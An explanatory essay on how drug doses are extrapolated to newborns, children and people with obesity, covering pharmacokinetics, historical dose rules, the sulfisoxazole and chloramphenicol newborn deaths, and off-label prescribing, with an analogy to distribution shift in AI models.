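# Drug dosing in children and in obesity: what it teaches about AI predictions for groups missing from the data

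## How a dose becomes an exposure, and what extrapolation assumes

Drug dosing is the choice of how much of a medicine a person should take, how often and by what route. Manufacturers set the dose of a new drug through trials, which have mostly enrolled adults of ordinary weight. Doctors also give these drugs to newborns, children and people with obesity, and when nobody has studied a drug in one of these groups, the dose is based on a prediction. Pharmacologists use the term extrapolation for using results from one population to make predictions about another that researchers have studied little or not at all.

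Most doses for children still derive from adult studies, according to NPS, an Australian medicines-information body, and much prescribing to children, especially newborns, is off-label because data are lacking. Off-label use means giving an approved product for an age, condition, dose or route that its official label does not cover. There is even less evidence for children with obesity. *Pharmacokinetics and Childhood Obesity* (Hernández-Gago, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that looked for dosing information on 70 commonly used drugs and found any for only 16.

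Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem. A model trained on one group of people will produce an answer for anyone whose data it receives, even if their subgroup supplied few or no training cases. The clearest example is medical AI trained on adults' records and then used on children. Pharmacologists have been making this kind of prediction for much longer, sometimes with fatal results, and have learned to distinguish several assumptions that are easy to confuse.

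### From dose to concentration

Pharmacokinetics is the study of how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a drug. *Back to basics* (Thomson, 2004), a refresher for pharmacists, starts with a flask of liquid. Dividing the amount of drug added to the flask by the measured concentration gives the volume of liquid. The same calculation in a patient gives the volume of distribution. If 100 mg injected into a vein produces 10 mg per litre of plasma, the volume is 10 litres. If 100 mg of another drug produces only 1 mg per litre, the volume is 100 litres, which is more than most people's bodies would hold. Pharmacologists therefore call the volume "apparent". It is very large when most of the drug has moved from the blood into fat or muscle, because little is left in the plasma.

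The volume of distribution sets the loading dose, a first dose large enough to reach the wanted concentration at once:

loading dose = volume of distribution × target concentration

Thomson works this through for phenytoin, a drug that stops prolonged seizures. With a typical volume of 0.7 litres per kilogram and a target of 20 mg per litre, the dose is 14 mg per kilogram, or 15 mg after adjusting for the salt form hospitals use. A 40 kg patient gets 600 mg and an 80 kg patient gets 1,200 mg. That last step is already an extrapolation, because doubling the weight doubles the right dose only if the second 40 kg takes up as much drug per kilogram as the first.

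Patients, unlike flasks, leak. Clearance is the volume of blood or plasma that the body frees of drug per unit of time, and it adds up across organs: in an example from StatPearls, an online clinical reference, kidneys that clear 20 ml a minute and a liver that clears 5 make a total of 25. When a patient receives a drug by steady infusion, the concentration climbs until the drug leaves as fast as it arrives, and then it levels off. At that point

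average steady concentration = dose rate ÷ clearance

Suppose a drip delivers 50 mg an hour to a patient whose clearance is 5 litres an hour. The concentration settles at 10 mg per litre, the dose rate divided by the clearance. On the same drip, a patient with a clearance of 2.5 litres an hour settles at 20 mg per litre. Halving clearance therefore doubles exposure, the drug concentration a person has over time. Pharmacologists often express exposure as the area under the concentration curve, which for one day at these steady levels is 240 mg·h per litre in the first patient and 480 in the second. Halving the second patient's dose rate would correct the difference, provided somebody knows that the clearance is low. For tablets, this calculation must also include the fraction of the dose that reaches the circulation. The calculation fails when the organs that remove the drug are working at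 full capacity, as they do with alcohol. Clearance then falls as the concentration rises, so a small increase in dose can raise exposure a lot.

Volume and clearance together fix the half-life, the time in which the concentration falls by half:

half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution ÷ clearance

Thomson remarks that half-lives belong to patients and not to drugs. The antibiotic gentamicin has a half-life of two to three hours in a young adult with healthy kidneys and of 24 hours or more in someone whose kidneys have nearly failed. Half-life also affects how soon a wrong dose becomes apparent, because a drug takes four to five half-lives to reach its steady level, according to StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs*. If both patients on the drip have a volume of 40 litres, their half-lives are about 5.5 and 11 hours. After twelve hours, their concentrations are roughly 7.8 and 10.6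 mg per litre. A doctor might well dismiss that difference, although one patient is on the way to twice the exposure of the other.

### Why exposure differs in newborns, children and people with obesity

Body water and fat affect the volume a drug spreads through. The review *Developmental Pharmacokinetics in Pediatric Populations* (2014) puts water at about 80% of a newborn's weight and 60% by the first birthday, and fat at 1–2% in a preterm baby, 10–15% at term and 20–25% at one year. Gentamicin dissolves in water, so its volume is larger in a newborn, at around 0.5 litres per kilogram compared with 0.25 to 0.3 in adults. The baby may therefore need a larger first dose per kilogram than an adult. But the baby's kidneys also remove gentamicin slowly, so later doses have to be smaller or further apart, and no single fraction of the adult dose can account for both differences.

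Newborns' kidneys filter much more slowly than adults', and the difference is fairly well measured. Kudgus Lokken, Illamola and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling*, report that a term newborn filters 2 to 4 ml a minute, which is only about a sixth to a third of the adult rate even after adjustment for body surface area. *Personalized Neonatal Therapy* gives a somewhat higher share, 30–40%, and lists reduced blood flow to the kidneys among the causes. Estimates differ more on when the deficit ends. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues report that filtration, again relative to body surface area, approaches adult values at one to two years. The 2014 review gives three to five months, so the choice of source matters for a six-month-old taking a drug cleared by the kidneys.

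The liver is harder to predict because its enzymes mature at different ages. The enzyme that handles most morphine reaches adult levels by two to six months, while one of those that process paracetamol takes until about age ten. Newborns clear the breathing stimulant theophylline two to three times more slowly than adults do, because the enzyme mainly responsible doesn't appear until one to three months of age. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Children’s Growth and Development and Pediatric Drug Studies* (2012), the activity of some liver enzymes grows faster than the child does from a few months to several years of age, and children may then need up to twice the adult dose per kilogram. Scaling the adult dose down in proportion to weight can therefore give a newborn a toxic dose and a toddler too little.

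Even a measured drug concentration needs careful interpretation in the youngest children. Some of the drug in the blood is attached to proteins, and only the unattached part acts. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues report that newborns have 75–80% of the adult level of albumin, the main carrier protein, and about half the adult level of another. The same total concentration can therefore include more active drug in a newborn than in an adult.

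In obesity the organs are mature, but their proportions and blood supply differ. Hernández-Gago and colleagues report that about 75% of a child's excess weight is fat and the rest is mainly lean tissue. Blood volume, the heart's output, and the liver's mass and blood flow all increase, but fat itself receives little blood. The volume of distribution for water-soluble drugs generally rises only slightly, as one would expect. Fat-soluble drugs do not reliably spread into the extra fat. Digoxin, a heart drug, dissolves in fat but distributes more to muscle, and its volume does not rise as expected.

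Obesity can raise or lower drug clearance. In adults with obesity, one liver enzyme, which handles about half of all drugs, is about 40% less active than usual, while another is 140% more active. Studies of the first enzyme in children contradict one another. More blood reaches the liver, but *Obesity-related drug-metabolizing enzyme expression alterations in the human liver* reports that swollen, fat-laden cells can narrow the organ's smallest vessels and restrict the flow. The kidneys tend to filter faster at first and more slowly once disease develops. *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Antimicrobials in Critically Ill Obese Patients* reports that the net effect may be a longer or shorter half-life for antibiotics. Obesity is therefore a weak guide to a patient's exposure unless one also knows the drug and the state of the patient's organs.

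### Whether the same exposure has the same effect

Even when a dose gives a child the right exposure, with concentrations matching those of the adults in whom the drug worked, the drug may not work in the child. Its effect also depends on the disease and on pharmacodynamics, meaning what the drug does to the body at a given concentration.

Regulators make this separation in their guidance. *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), which the US Food and Drug Administration shares with regulators abroad, treats differences in how the body handles a drug as causes of different exposure, and differences in the drug's target as causes of a different response to the same exposure. Its definition of paediatric extrapolation assumes that the course of the disease and the expected response are "sufficiently similar" in the two populations. In one hypothetical example, a receptor does not exist in the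 first six months of life, so a drug that acts only on that receptor will not work in a baby of that age at any dose.

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is a real and subtler case. *Developmental Pharmacokinetics in Pediatric Populations* describes a study by Takahashi and colleagues that measured the active drug in children before puberty, adolescents and adults. Average concentrations were comparable across the groups, but the youngest children's blood clotted significantly more slowly than the adults' did. Matching exposure would have given those children too strong an effect.

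The same diagnosis can also have different causes in children and adults. High blood pressure usually results from kidney disease in children, but usually has no single identifiable cause in adults. Most causes of heart failure in adults also differ from those in children, but FDA considers dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, similar enough at both ages to support extrapolation. It may therefore make more sense to compare specific forms of a disease than whole diagnoses.

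It is hard to say how often true differences in response occur. The 2014 review traces most apparent age differences in efficacy or side effects to pharmacokinetics, but this offers little reassurance because researchers have not looked hard for differences in response itself. The same review describes knowledge of how receptors develop as scant, and Hernández-Gago and colleagues find very few studies of altered drug response in children with obesity. Part of the reason is that response takes more work to study than exposure. A few blood samples from each of a modest number of patients can establish exposure, but to establish response, researchers must follow patients until the treatment works or fails.

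### The counterpart in a statistical model

A statistical model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. Its builders fit the rule to training data, past cases that record both the inputs and the right answer. The training cases correspond to the trial population, and a model can go wrong on new people in two ways that resemble the pharmacologist's two worries.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat has not changed. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether flu patients will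 recover or develop complications, in a clinic that later widens its definition of "complication", so the right answers change even though the patients are the same as before.

The parallel with drugs is close if we treat the blood concentration as the input and the effect as the answer. A newborn who clears a drug slowly has an unusual input, while a child on warfarin has an ordinary input but an unusual answer. Monitoring only concentrations would miss the problem in the child on warfarin.

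Better monitoring of inputs would not solve that problem. Two hospitals could send a model patients with identical spreads of age, weight and laboratory values. Patients at one might respond as the training patients did, while at the other twice as many bleed at every drug level. A program that checks only inputs must, chance aside, reach the same conclusion about both hospitals, so it is wrong about at least one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a proof on this idea. Adding more patients without recorded outcomes would describe the inputs more precisely but still not distinguish the hospitals. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) concludes that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new cases from their inputs without assumptions about the kind of shift.

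A model can predict outcomes for a new group from the group's inputs if the relation between inputs and outcomes that it learned from other groups still holds. Similarly, concentrations measured in children are enough to choose a dose if equal concentrations have equal effects in children and adults. In both fields, support for the assumption has to come from something other than the inputs, such as biology or a sample of known outcomes.

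The usual statement of covariate shift requires new inputs to fall within the range of the training data, so it does not cover people who lie wholly outside that range. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the training data leave the relation between inputs and outcomes undefined there, because any value fits the data equally well. For example, a trial in people aged 18 to 70 does not define how clearance relates to age at two weeks. A program can easily detect that a two-week-old is out of range, but predicting what the drug will do requires knowledge about newborn livers and kidneys.

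Whether a difference shows up in the inputs also depends on what people choose to record. A dosing rule that uses only weight treats two 110 kg men identically, even if one is tall and muscular and the other is short with obesity. If they clear a drug differently, the relation between weight and clearance appears to have changed. Adding height to the rule lets a program tell the men apart. Richer records can reveal some hidden differences, but far from all of them. Takahashi and colleagues, for example, found the children's stronger response to warfarin by measuring how their blood clotted once they were taking the drug.

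## Dose fractions and the deaths of newborns, up to 1962

For much of the twentieth century, doctors who had no studies of a drug in children gave a fraction of the adult dose. Young's rule takes the fraction from the child's age in years, and Clark's rule takes it from weight in pounds:

Young's rule: child's dose = adult dose × age ÷ (age + 12)

Clark's rule: child's dose = adult dose × weight ÷ 150

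Clark's rule assumes an adult of 150 pounds, or 68 kg, and gives everyone the same amount of drug per kilogram. A later method uses the surface area of the body, which doctors read off a chart from height and weight. An adult has about 1.73 square metres, so

surface area rule: child's dose = adult dose × surface area ÷ 1.73

Take a two-year-old who weighs 12 kg (26.5 pounds) and is 87 cm tall, and a drug with an adult dose of 500 mg. Young's rule gives 2/14 of that, or 71 mg. Clark's rule gives 88 mg. The child's surface area is about 0.54 square metres, so the surface area rule gives 156 mg, more than twice the dose from Young's rule. The disagreement is much larger if we work out the fractions for the same child at two weeks old, and smaller at eight years:

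| Age and size | Young's rule | Clark's rule | Surface area rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks, 3.6 kg, 52 cm | 0.3% | 5% | 13% |
| 2 years, 12 kg, 87 cm | 14% | 18% | 31% |
| 8 years, 25 kg, 128 cm | 40% | 37% | 54% |

At two weeks of age, the highest fraction is about 40 times the lowest. Young's rule gives a dose of zero on the day of birth. Fried's rule, which doctors used for infants, divides the age in months by 150. At two weeks it gives about 0.3% of the adult dose, almost the same as Young's rule.

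These rules give different doses, but they are all based on the assumption that a child differs from an adult only in degree. Each multiplies the adult dose by a fraction that depends on the child's age or size and is the same for every drug. When a drug is taken regularly, a child reaches the adult's steady concentration only if that fraction equals the child's clearance divided by the adult's. Clark's rule is therefore right for the two-year-old only if the child clears 18% as much blood per minute as an adult does, whichever organ or enzyme removes the drug. Pharmacologists now correct for age with maturation functions, curves that give the share of adult function an organ has reached. They had no such correction in the 1950s, and the assumption failed badly for two drugs given to premature babies.

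### The sulfisoxazole trial

Bacterial infections in premature babies were hard to recognise early, so in the late 1940s some nurseries began giving antibacterial drugs to babies who showed no sign of infection. Doctors in Edinburgh and Malmö reported good results. William Silverman, a paediatrician at Babies Hospital in New York, describes what followed in *Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1980), a history of treatments that harmed premature babies, including some from his own unit. The practice never spread widely in Europe, but American nurseries adopted it quickly after a leading Boston doctor recommended it in 1949. In 1953 Silverman's unit chose penicillin with sulfisoxazole, a sulfonamide drug that needed only one or two injections a day to keep a satisfactory level in the blood. The staff used this combination for a year and a half without seeing any sign of trouble.

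Their confidence in untested routines fell in 1954, when a national trial showed that liberal use of oxygen was blinding premature babies. By then, doctors were considering another antibiotic, oxytetracycline, to prevent infections. Silverman's team decided to compare it with the established combination, though they expected little difference.

*A Difference in Mortality Rate and Incidence of Kernicterus Among Premature Infants* (Silverman, 1956) reported the results for 193 babies of low birth weight. The team sorted the babies into three weight bands and randomly assigned the babies in each band to one of two treatments.

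| Outcome | Oxytetracycline | Penicillin with sulfisoxazole |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 5 days | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Died within 28 days | 27.8% | 63.2% |
| Had kernicterus, among babies who died within 28 days and had an autopsy | 4.5% | 43.2% |

Over four weeks, the established treatment, which included sulfisoxazole, led to about 35 more deaths per 100 babies than oxytetracycline did. Much of the difference was explained by kernicterus, which is brain damage from bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice. If the autopsied babies were typical of those who died, about 27 of every 100 babies on sulfisoxazole died with kernicterus, compared with about one in 100 on oxytetracycline. That would account for around three-quarters of the extra deaths. Infection did not explain the difference, since autopsies found bacteria in the blood less often in the sulfisoxazole group.

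The trial had no untreated group, so on its own it could show only that one treatment was far deadlier than the other. The case that sulfisoxazole caused the deaths became much stronger in 1959, when researchers worked out how it could have done so. Bilirubin comes from the breakdown of red blood cells and travels in the blood attached to albumin until the liver processes it. A newborn's liver does this slowly, so bilirubin builds up, and newborns also have less albumin than adults. Odell showed in the laboratory that sulfonamides displace bilirubin from albumin, leaving the bilirubin free to enter the brain. Johnson and colleagues then demonstrated the effect in newborn rats with inherited jaundice.

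A better estimate of the babies' clearance would not have revealed this danger. The injections kept sulfisoxazole at the level the doctors wanted, which adults can usually tolerate because a mature liver leaves little bilirubin for the drug to displace. As with the children on warfarin, the same concentration could have a different effect in babies than in adults. The babies also had jaundice, which made an otherwise useful drug dangerous, and none of the dosing rules accounted for it.

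### Chloramphenicol and grey baby syndrome

After the sulfisoxazole trial, doctors continued to give preventive treatment, but with different drugs. Penicillin had brought some infections under control, but coliform bacteria, which normally live in the gut, were becoming a more prominent cause of illness in nurseries. *Safe and effective chloramphenicol dosages for premature infants* (1961), which discusses the premature centre at Los Angeles County Hospital, explains that doctors turned to the antibiotic chloramphenicol because these bacteria were more consistently sensitive to it than to other drugs.

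In October 1956 Hattie Alexander, an authority on infectious disease at Columbia University, proposed testing chloramphenicol with two other drugs in babies who weighed less than 2 kg at birth. She knew about the sulfisoxazole deaths and wanted a controlled trial. She suggested 100 mg per kilogram a day, the dose doctors already used in older infants and children. Like Clark's rule, this scaled the dose by weight alone. She made the proposal publicly only once, at a seminar in a New York hotel, but according to *Retrolental Fibroplasia* doctors in every state were soon using the drugs without the trial.

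Nurses and doctors then began to see a new illness in newborns. On the third or fourth day of life, a baby's abdomen swelled and the baby vomited, turned pale and breathed irregularly. Circulation then failed, the skin turned ashen grey, and the baby died within hours. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a 1959 report of three newborns with this grey baby syndrome as an early account. In October 1959, Kent and Wideman traced a rise in deaths to antibiotics given preventively to babies born after their mothers' membranes had ruptured early. In December, Burns, Hodgman and Cass published a controlled trial from Los Angeles in which babies who received chloramphenicol died at a substantially higher rate than untreated babies over the same period. Unlike the New York trial, this trial could show that a preventive treatment was worse than no treatment.

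Adults remove most chloramphenicol in two steps. The liver first attaches a sugar-like molecule, glucuronic acid, to the drug (glucuronidation), which makes it easier to excrete, and the kidneys then pass the product into the urine. The kidneys also excrete some of the drug unchanged, about 10–12% of the total in adults, according to the StatPearls (2024) entry on the syndrome. In newborns, especially premature ones, the liver enzyme for glucuronidation is immature and the kidneys excrete both forms poorly. Each dose therefore arrives before the baby has removed much of the last one. The concentration can keep climbing for days, which would explain why a baby might seem well after the first few injections.

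At high concentrations, chloramphenicol stops mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, from making the proteins they need. Cells throughout the body then run short of energy. Fang, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Chloramphenicol-induced gray baby syndrome*, describe how this can become a cycle in which the drug weakens the heart, less blood reaches the liver, clearance falls further and the concentration rises again. StatPearls adds that chloramphenicol displaces bilirubin much as sulfisoxazole does. Fang and colleagues do not include this in their explanation, and failing energy production and a weakened heart seem to explain the sudden collapse of a baby's circulation better than displaced bilirubin does.

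In 1960 Weiss, Glazko and Weston published a study of how newborns handle chloramphenicol. Fang and colleagues reproduce the daily doses recommended that year: 25 mg per kilogram for premature babies under 30 days old, 50 mg for full-term newborns and 100 mg for infants older than 30 days. Under these recommendations, a premature baby weighing 1.5 kg would receive 37.5 mg a day instead of 150 mg. The surface area rule would have made the original overdose worse, because small bodies have more surface for their weight. Scaling down a typical 10 kg child's daily dose of 1,000 mg by surface area gives this baby about 280 mg.

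Toxicity is relatively unlikely at blood levels of 15 to 25 mg per litre, but grey baby syndrome is associated with levels above 50. If the reduced dose kept a premature baby at 20 mg per litre, the old dose would take the same baby towards 80, even if clearance fell no further. Fang and colleagues credit the new recommendations with greatly reducing toxicity. The current US label halves the daily dose for full-term babies up to two weeks old and calls for careful monitoring of blood levels.

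Older patients can also develop the syndrome if they take enough chloramphenicol. The 19 published cases that Fang and colleagues reviewed included three adolescents and an adult, and the measured blood levels were above 50 mg per litre in all but one patient. This suggests that newborns were vulnerable mainly because they cleared the drug slowly, and a lower dose could correct for that. Sulfisoxazole was dangerous because of what it did in a jaundiced baby's blood, so doctors had to stop using it.

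Much of the biology needed to predict the chloramphenicol deaths was already in print. The 1961 article on safe doses cites work from 1950 on the drug's breakdown products in urine and on the kidneys of young infants. It also cites a 1958 article by Vest that linked newborn jaundice to insufficient glucuronide formation. The same weakness in the liver lets both bilirubin and chloramphenicol build up. Vest's article came too late for Alexander's proposal, but it appeared while doctors were still giving newborns the full dose. A pharmacologist who put these findings together could have predicted harm, though probably not how many babies would die.

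### How routine treatment hid the deaths

Premature babies often died whatever their doctors did. *A History of Neonatal Medicine* (Lussky, Cifuentes and Siddappa, 2005) reports that in the 1940s about 50% of babies who weighed less than 1,800 grams at birth survived to 28 days. Joan Hodgman trained at the Los Angeles hospital where she later helped run the chloramphenicol trial. In an oral history for the American Academy of Pediatrics, she said that her main job in the nursery each morning as a trainee was to sign a foot-high stack of charts for babies who had died overnight. Many of them had weighed less than a kilogram, and the staff had expected them to die, so a few more deaths would hardly have stood out.

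The extra deaths also had plausible explanations. Kernicterus was already a known complication of jaundice, and severe influenza epidemics in the late 1950s caused many pneumonia deaths in the nurseries where babies were receiving chloramphenicol. Three newborns who received the drug after surgery, at up to 117 mg per kilogram a day, died suddenly after lying quietly with good colour, and pathologists found no cause at autopsy.

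Doctors who judged a preventive drug by infections could even conclude that it was working. Silverman's unit saw relatively few fatal infections during the year and a half it used sulfisoxazole, and the babies on that drug in the trial had fewer infections than the others. But in two surveys cited in the 1961 article, infection accounted for only about 15% of deaths among premature babies. At that rate, in a nursery where 30 of every 100 babies died, preventing every fatal infection would have saved four or five of them, while the sulfisoxazole group had 35 extra deaths per 100.

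Total deaths were a better measure, but they meant little without a comparison to similar babies who had not received the drug. Once a nursery treated everyone, its doctors could compare their results only with earlier years or with other hospitals, where the babies and their care might differ. Such comparisons also misled doctors about other treatments. In 1953 a doctor in North Carolina reported that all 18 newborns he had treated for breathing trouble with a detergent mist had recovered, while 64% of 45 babies with similar symptoms had died at five nearby hospitals. Silverman's team then tested the mist in a controlled trial of 200 babies and found no benefit.

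Even in a controlled trial, harm goes unnoticed until someone checks the results. Silverman (2003), in *Personal reflections on lessons learned from randomized trials involving newborn infants*, recalls that his team had agreed not to look at the results of the antibiotic trial until the last baby had enrolled, so that they would not be tempted to stop when a favoured treatment was ahead. They later realised that they would have stopped sooner if they had looked earlier. For later trials they adapted a method that statisticians had devised for testing batches of torpedoes, which let them check results as they came in and stop when the difference crossed a limit set in advance.

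Some colleagues still doubted the trial's result. The neuropathologist, who had examined the babies' brains without knowing which drug each baby had received, refused to put his name on the article and dismissed the findings as "Mere statistics!" Nobody ever reported how many babies sulfisoxazole killed across the United States. In 1962, Congress set rules for testing new drugs after thalidomide had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies abroad. But Silverman wrote in 1980 that researchers still rarely ran controlled drug trials in newborns.

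## Warning labels and off-label prescribing for children, 1962 to 2026

The 1962 law required drug companies to prove that a new drug was safe and to show in well-controlled studies that it worked, but it did not require those studies to include children. Once a company had tested a drug in adults and won approval for adults, doctors could legally prescribe it to patients of any age. But the family of a child harmed by the drug might sue the company, so companies began printing warnings on their labels. Earl Ettienne and Klaus Rose, who think most separate drug studies in children are unnecessary, quote several of these warnings in Pharmacy Times' *Have Children Truly Ever Been ‘Therapeutic Orphans?’* (2023). One reads "should not be given to children". In another, the company admits that it lacks the studies it would need to advise on treating infants and children. The first warning sounds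 as if the drug had been found dangerous to children, but a doctor could not tell from it whether anyone had ever given the drug to a child.

Harry Shirkey, a paediatrician who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' committee on drugs, called children "therapeutic orphans" at a conference in 1963 and in print in 1968. He meant that the new standards of proof had left children out. Doctors could either obey the labels and withhold modern medicines from children, or ignore the labels and give children doses nobody had tested. Shirkey asked how a jury would judge a doctor who admitted prescribing against a printed warning. He proposed separate studies of safety and efficacy in children.

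By 1972 Shirkey had lost patience. According to the historian Cynthia Connolly's *Creating the "Therapeutic Orphan"*, he asked whether Congress had meant children to be "singled out for neglect" by its drug laws of 1938 and 1962. The question was pointed because both laws followed harm to children: Congress passed the first after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and the second after the thalidomide disaster. Shirkey also asked whether industry, paediatricians or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should fix the problem.

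Drug companies had little reason to run studies in children voluntarily. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) notes that children make up about a quarter of the US population but are usually healthy, so they are a small market for most drugs. Even in asthma, a common childhood illness, three-quarters of patients are adults. A study in children may need many hospitals to find enough patients in each age group, and a new liquid form of the drug for those too young to swallow tablets. Approval for adults weakened the case for a study further, because the company could already profit from sales to children, and parents who could get the drug on prescription had less reason to enrol a child in a trial.

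According to the same report, 78% of drugs in the Physicians' Desk Reference, a compendium of US drug labels, lacked sufficient information for use in children in 1973. In 1991, 81% carried a disclaimer or an age restriction. These surveys counted slightly different things, so they do not prove that labelling got worse, but the gap clearly remained after nearly two decades. Some of the drugs treat diseases that children rarely get, but even among newly approved drugs that could be useful to children, 44% had no paediatric labelling in 1991 and 63% had none in 1996.

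### Doses from handbooks

Doctors went on prescribing, as Shirkey complained. They worked from their own experience, published case reports, expert guidelines and tables of scaled adult doses. National handbooks now gather much of this advice, and their doses are often crude. In *Discontinuities and disruptions in drug dosage guidelines for the paediatric population*, Chitty, Chan and colleagues examined about 450 treatments in the 2015 edition of Australia's handbook for children. For 63% of them, the handbook gave the same dose per kilogram at every age, which is Clark's rule in modern form. It used body surface area to set the dose for only about 2%.

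A constant dose per kilogram differs greatly from a dose scaled to surface area. The handbook's typical newborn weighs 3.3 kg and is 50 cm long, with a surface area of about 0.21 square metres. Its typical 17-year-old weighs 62 kg and is 160 cm tall, with a surface area of about 1.66 square metres. The teenager is 19 times as heavy but has only eight times the surface area, so at the same dose per kilogram the teenager receives about 2.4 times as much drug per square metre. The steroid dexamethasone follows this pattern. Chitty and colleagues report that doses commonly differ from scaled doses by a factor of two or more.

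The handbook may still be right in some cases, since a newborn with immature kidneys may well need less drug per square metre than a teenager. A constant dose per kilogram is more likely to be wrong for toddlers.

Sudden jumps in dose are harder to defend. The recommended dose of the antibiotic cefuroxime per square metre of body surface rises abruptly at age two, then falls gradually until age 12. The recommended doses are multiples of a 250 mg tablet, and nothing in a child's body changes that abruptly at age two. Doses of desmopressin, a hormone drug, don't match the tablet size. A typical one-year-old with a rare form of diabetes needs 10 micrograms at a time, but the tablets contain 200, so a parent would have to give a twentieth of a tablet. For digoxin, which has a narrow gap between a useful and a poisonous dose, the handbook lowers the dose per kilogram in steps as children grow,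 and the dose per square metre varies much less.

### How common off-label prescribing is

Newborns in intensive care receive the most off-label drugs. *Off-Label Medication Use in a Serbian Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Martić, Jančić and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a year of prescriptions for 257 babies. Of the 1,919 prescriptions, 85.6% were off-label, and 98.1% of the babies received at least one off-label drug.

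These figures partly reflect national drug labels, so the same treatment could count as off-label in one country and on-label in another. Gentamicin, which 91% of the babies received, counted as off-label because the dose or the dosing interval differed from the Serbian label, although guidelines for newborns widely recommend the doses the unit used. Caffeine counted as on-label in Serbia, but studies in southern Italy and Ireland found it was the most common off-label drug in newborns.

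The share is lower on hospital wards but still large. In *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2024) pooled 45 studies and found that 56% of prescriptions for children in hospital were off-label or unlicensed (the product itself had no marketing approval). Including newborn units raised that figure. In *Adverse drug reactions and off-label and unlicensed medicines in children*, Bellis, Kirkham and colleagues (2013) found a combined share of 31% overall and 59% for newborns at a British children's hospital.

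The broadest figures for children outside hospital come from a study of US office visits between 2006 and 2015. Rutgers' *Office-based doctors are ordering medications off-label for children at increasing rates* reports that doctors ordered at least one off-label drug in about 19% of all visits. Among visits where doctors ordered any drug, the share was 83% for newborns, 49% for infants and about 40% for older children. The overall share among these visits rose from 42% to 47% over the decade, despite new laws meant to encourage studies in children.

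Rates of off-label prescribing for children vary widely by specialty. *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* (Ji, Wang and Wang, 2025) found that 10% of 22,487 prescriptions at an ear, nose and throat clinic in Beijing were off-label. *Off-label use of psychotropic drugs in youth* reports a rate of 55% for psychiatric drugs dispensed to Norwegians aged 18 or under in 2019, or 95% excluding drugs for hyperactivity.

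The reasons for off-label prescribing also change with age. In the US visits, about 75% of off-label orders were for an unapproved condition and 18% were off-label because of the patient's age, according to the medical news site MDedge. In the Serbian newborn unit, age and dose were the main reasons. A better dose calculation would help a newborn given an adult drug, because the main uncertainty is often how the baby's body will handle it. But one of the common off-label orders in the US study was an antidepressant for attention deficit disorder, and a better dose calculation would not help a ten-year-old given that drug, because the uncertainty is whether it treats the condition at all.

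An off-label treatment can still have good evidence behind it. A company may never apply to add a use to the label even after good trials support it, especially if a government agency or a charity ran the trials. Drugs approved for vomiting caused by chemotherapy, for example, also work well in children vomiting because of a virus. Many cancer treatments for children follow tested protocols that the labels do not mention.

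Still, strong evidence for off-label prescribing to children is uncommon. *Advancing evidence-based treatment of infectious diseases in children with real-world data* cites a study of the Dutch children's formulary in which 42% of prescription records were off-label, and high-quality evidence supported only 14% of those. *Recommendations on Off-Label Drug Use in Pediatric Guidelines* covers 605 recommendations, 82 of which advised against an off-label use. About 14% of the recommendations cited no source. Of the sources cited, 14% were randomised trials in children and 21% were studies of adults. Fewer than a quarter of the recommendations had a grade on a standard scale of evidence quality. Of those with a reported grade, about nine in ten had one of the two lowest grades, and only one had the highest.

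### Whether off-label prescribing harms children

Bellis and colleagues carried out one of the largest studies of this question. From a year of admissions they took 694 children who had a probable or definite adverse drug reaction, and matched each with a child admitted at about the same time who had none. They then classified each course of medicine and recorded whether it had contributed to a reaction. About 6% of courses within the terms of the licence had done so, compared with 12% of off-label courses and 15% of unlicensed ones. Taking the last two together, the odds were 2.25 times as high as for authorised use. (Because half of the children were chosen for having had a reaction, the percentages overstate how often reactions happen on a ward.)

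The comparison mixes very different drugs. Fentanyl, a strong opioid, contributed to a reaction in 48% of its courses, and all but one of those courses were off-label, mostly for pain after surgery. Opioids often cause side effects whether or not their use is off-label. When Bellis and colleagues removed morphine and fentanyl from the analysis, the odds ratio fell from 2.25 to 1.82. Paracetamol had the opposite effect on the comparison. Doctors often gave more of it than the label recommended, with hardly any recorded reactions, so drugs given above the recommended dose looked safer than authorised ones.

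Among children below the minimum age or weight on the label, about 19% of drug courses contributed to an adverse reaction, and the odds were 3.5 times those for authorised use. Bellis and colleagues link this to the lack of pharmacokinetic data for such children. But their counts suggest a narrower problem, because morphine accounts for 88 of the 112 courses implicated in this group. Without morphine, the share falls to about 6%, close to the 5% for authorised courses of other drugs.

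Morphine courses given to children under the minimum age or weight led to reactions 47% of the time, compared with 28% for authorised courses. Because both groups received the same drug, this comparison is better evidence of a real difference than the overall odds ratio. Young infants clear morphine slowly, which could explain some of the gap. But the groups may also have differed in how ill they were or how they received the drug, and the counts do not adjust for that.

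Sicker children also receive more drugs of every kind, which gives them more chances of a reaction. In a separate analysis, Bellis and colleagues allowed for this, as well as for age, sex, cancer and general anaesthesia. Each additional off-label or unlicensed drug raised the rate of reactions by 27%, and each additional authorised drug raised it by 22%. This small difference is well within the statistical uncertainty. General anaesthesia multiplied the rate by about five.

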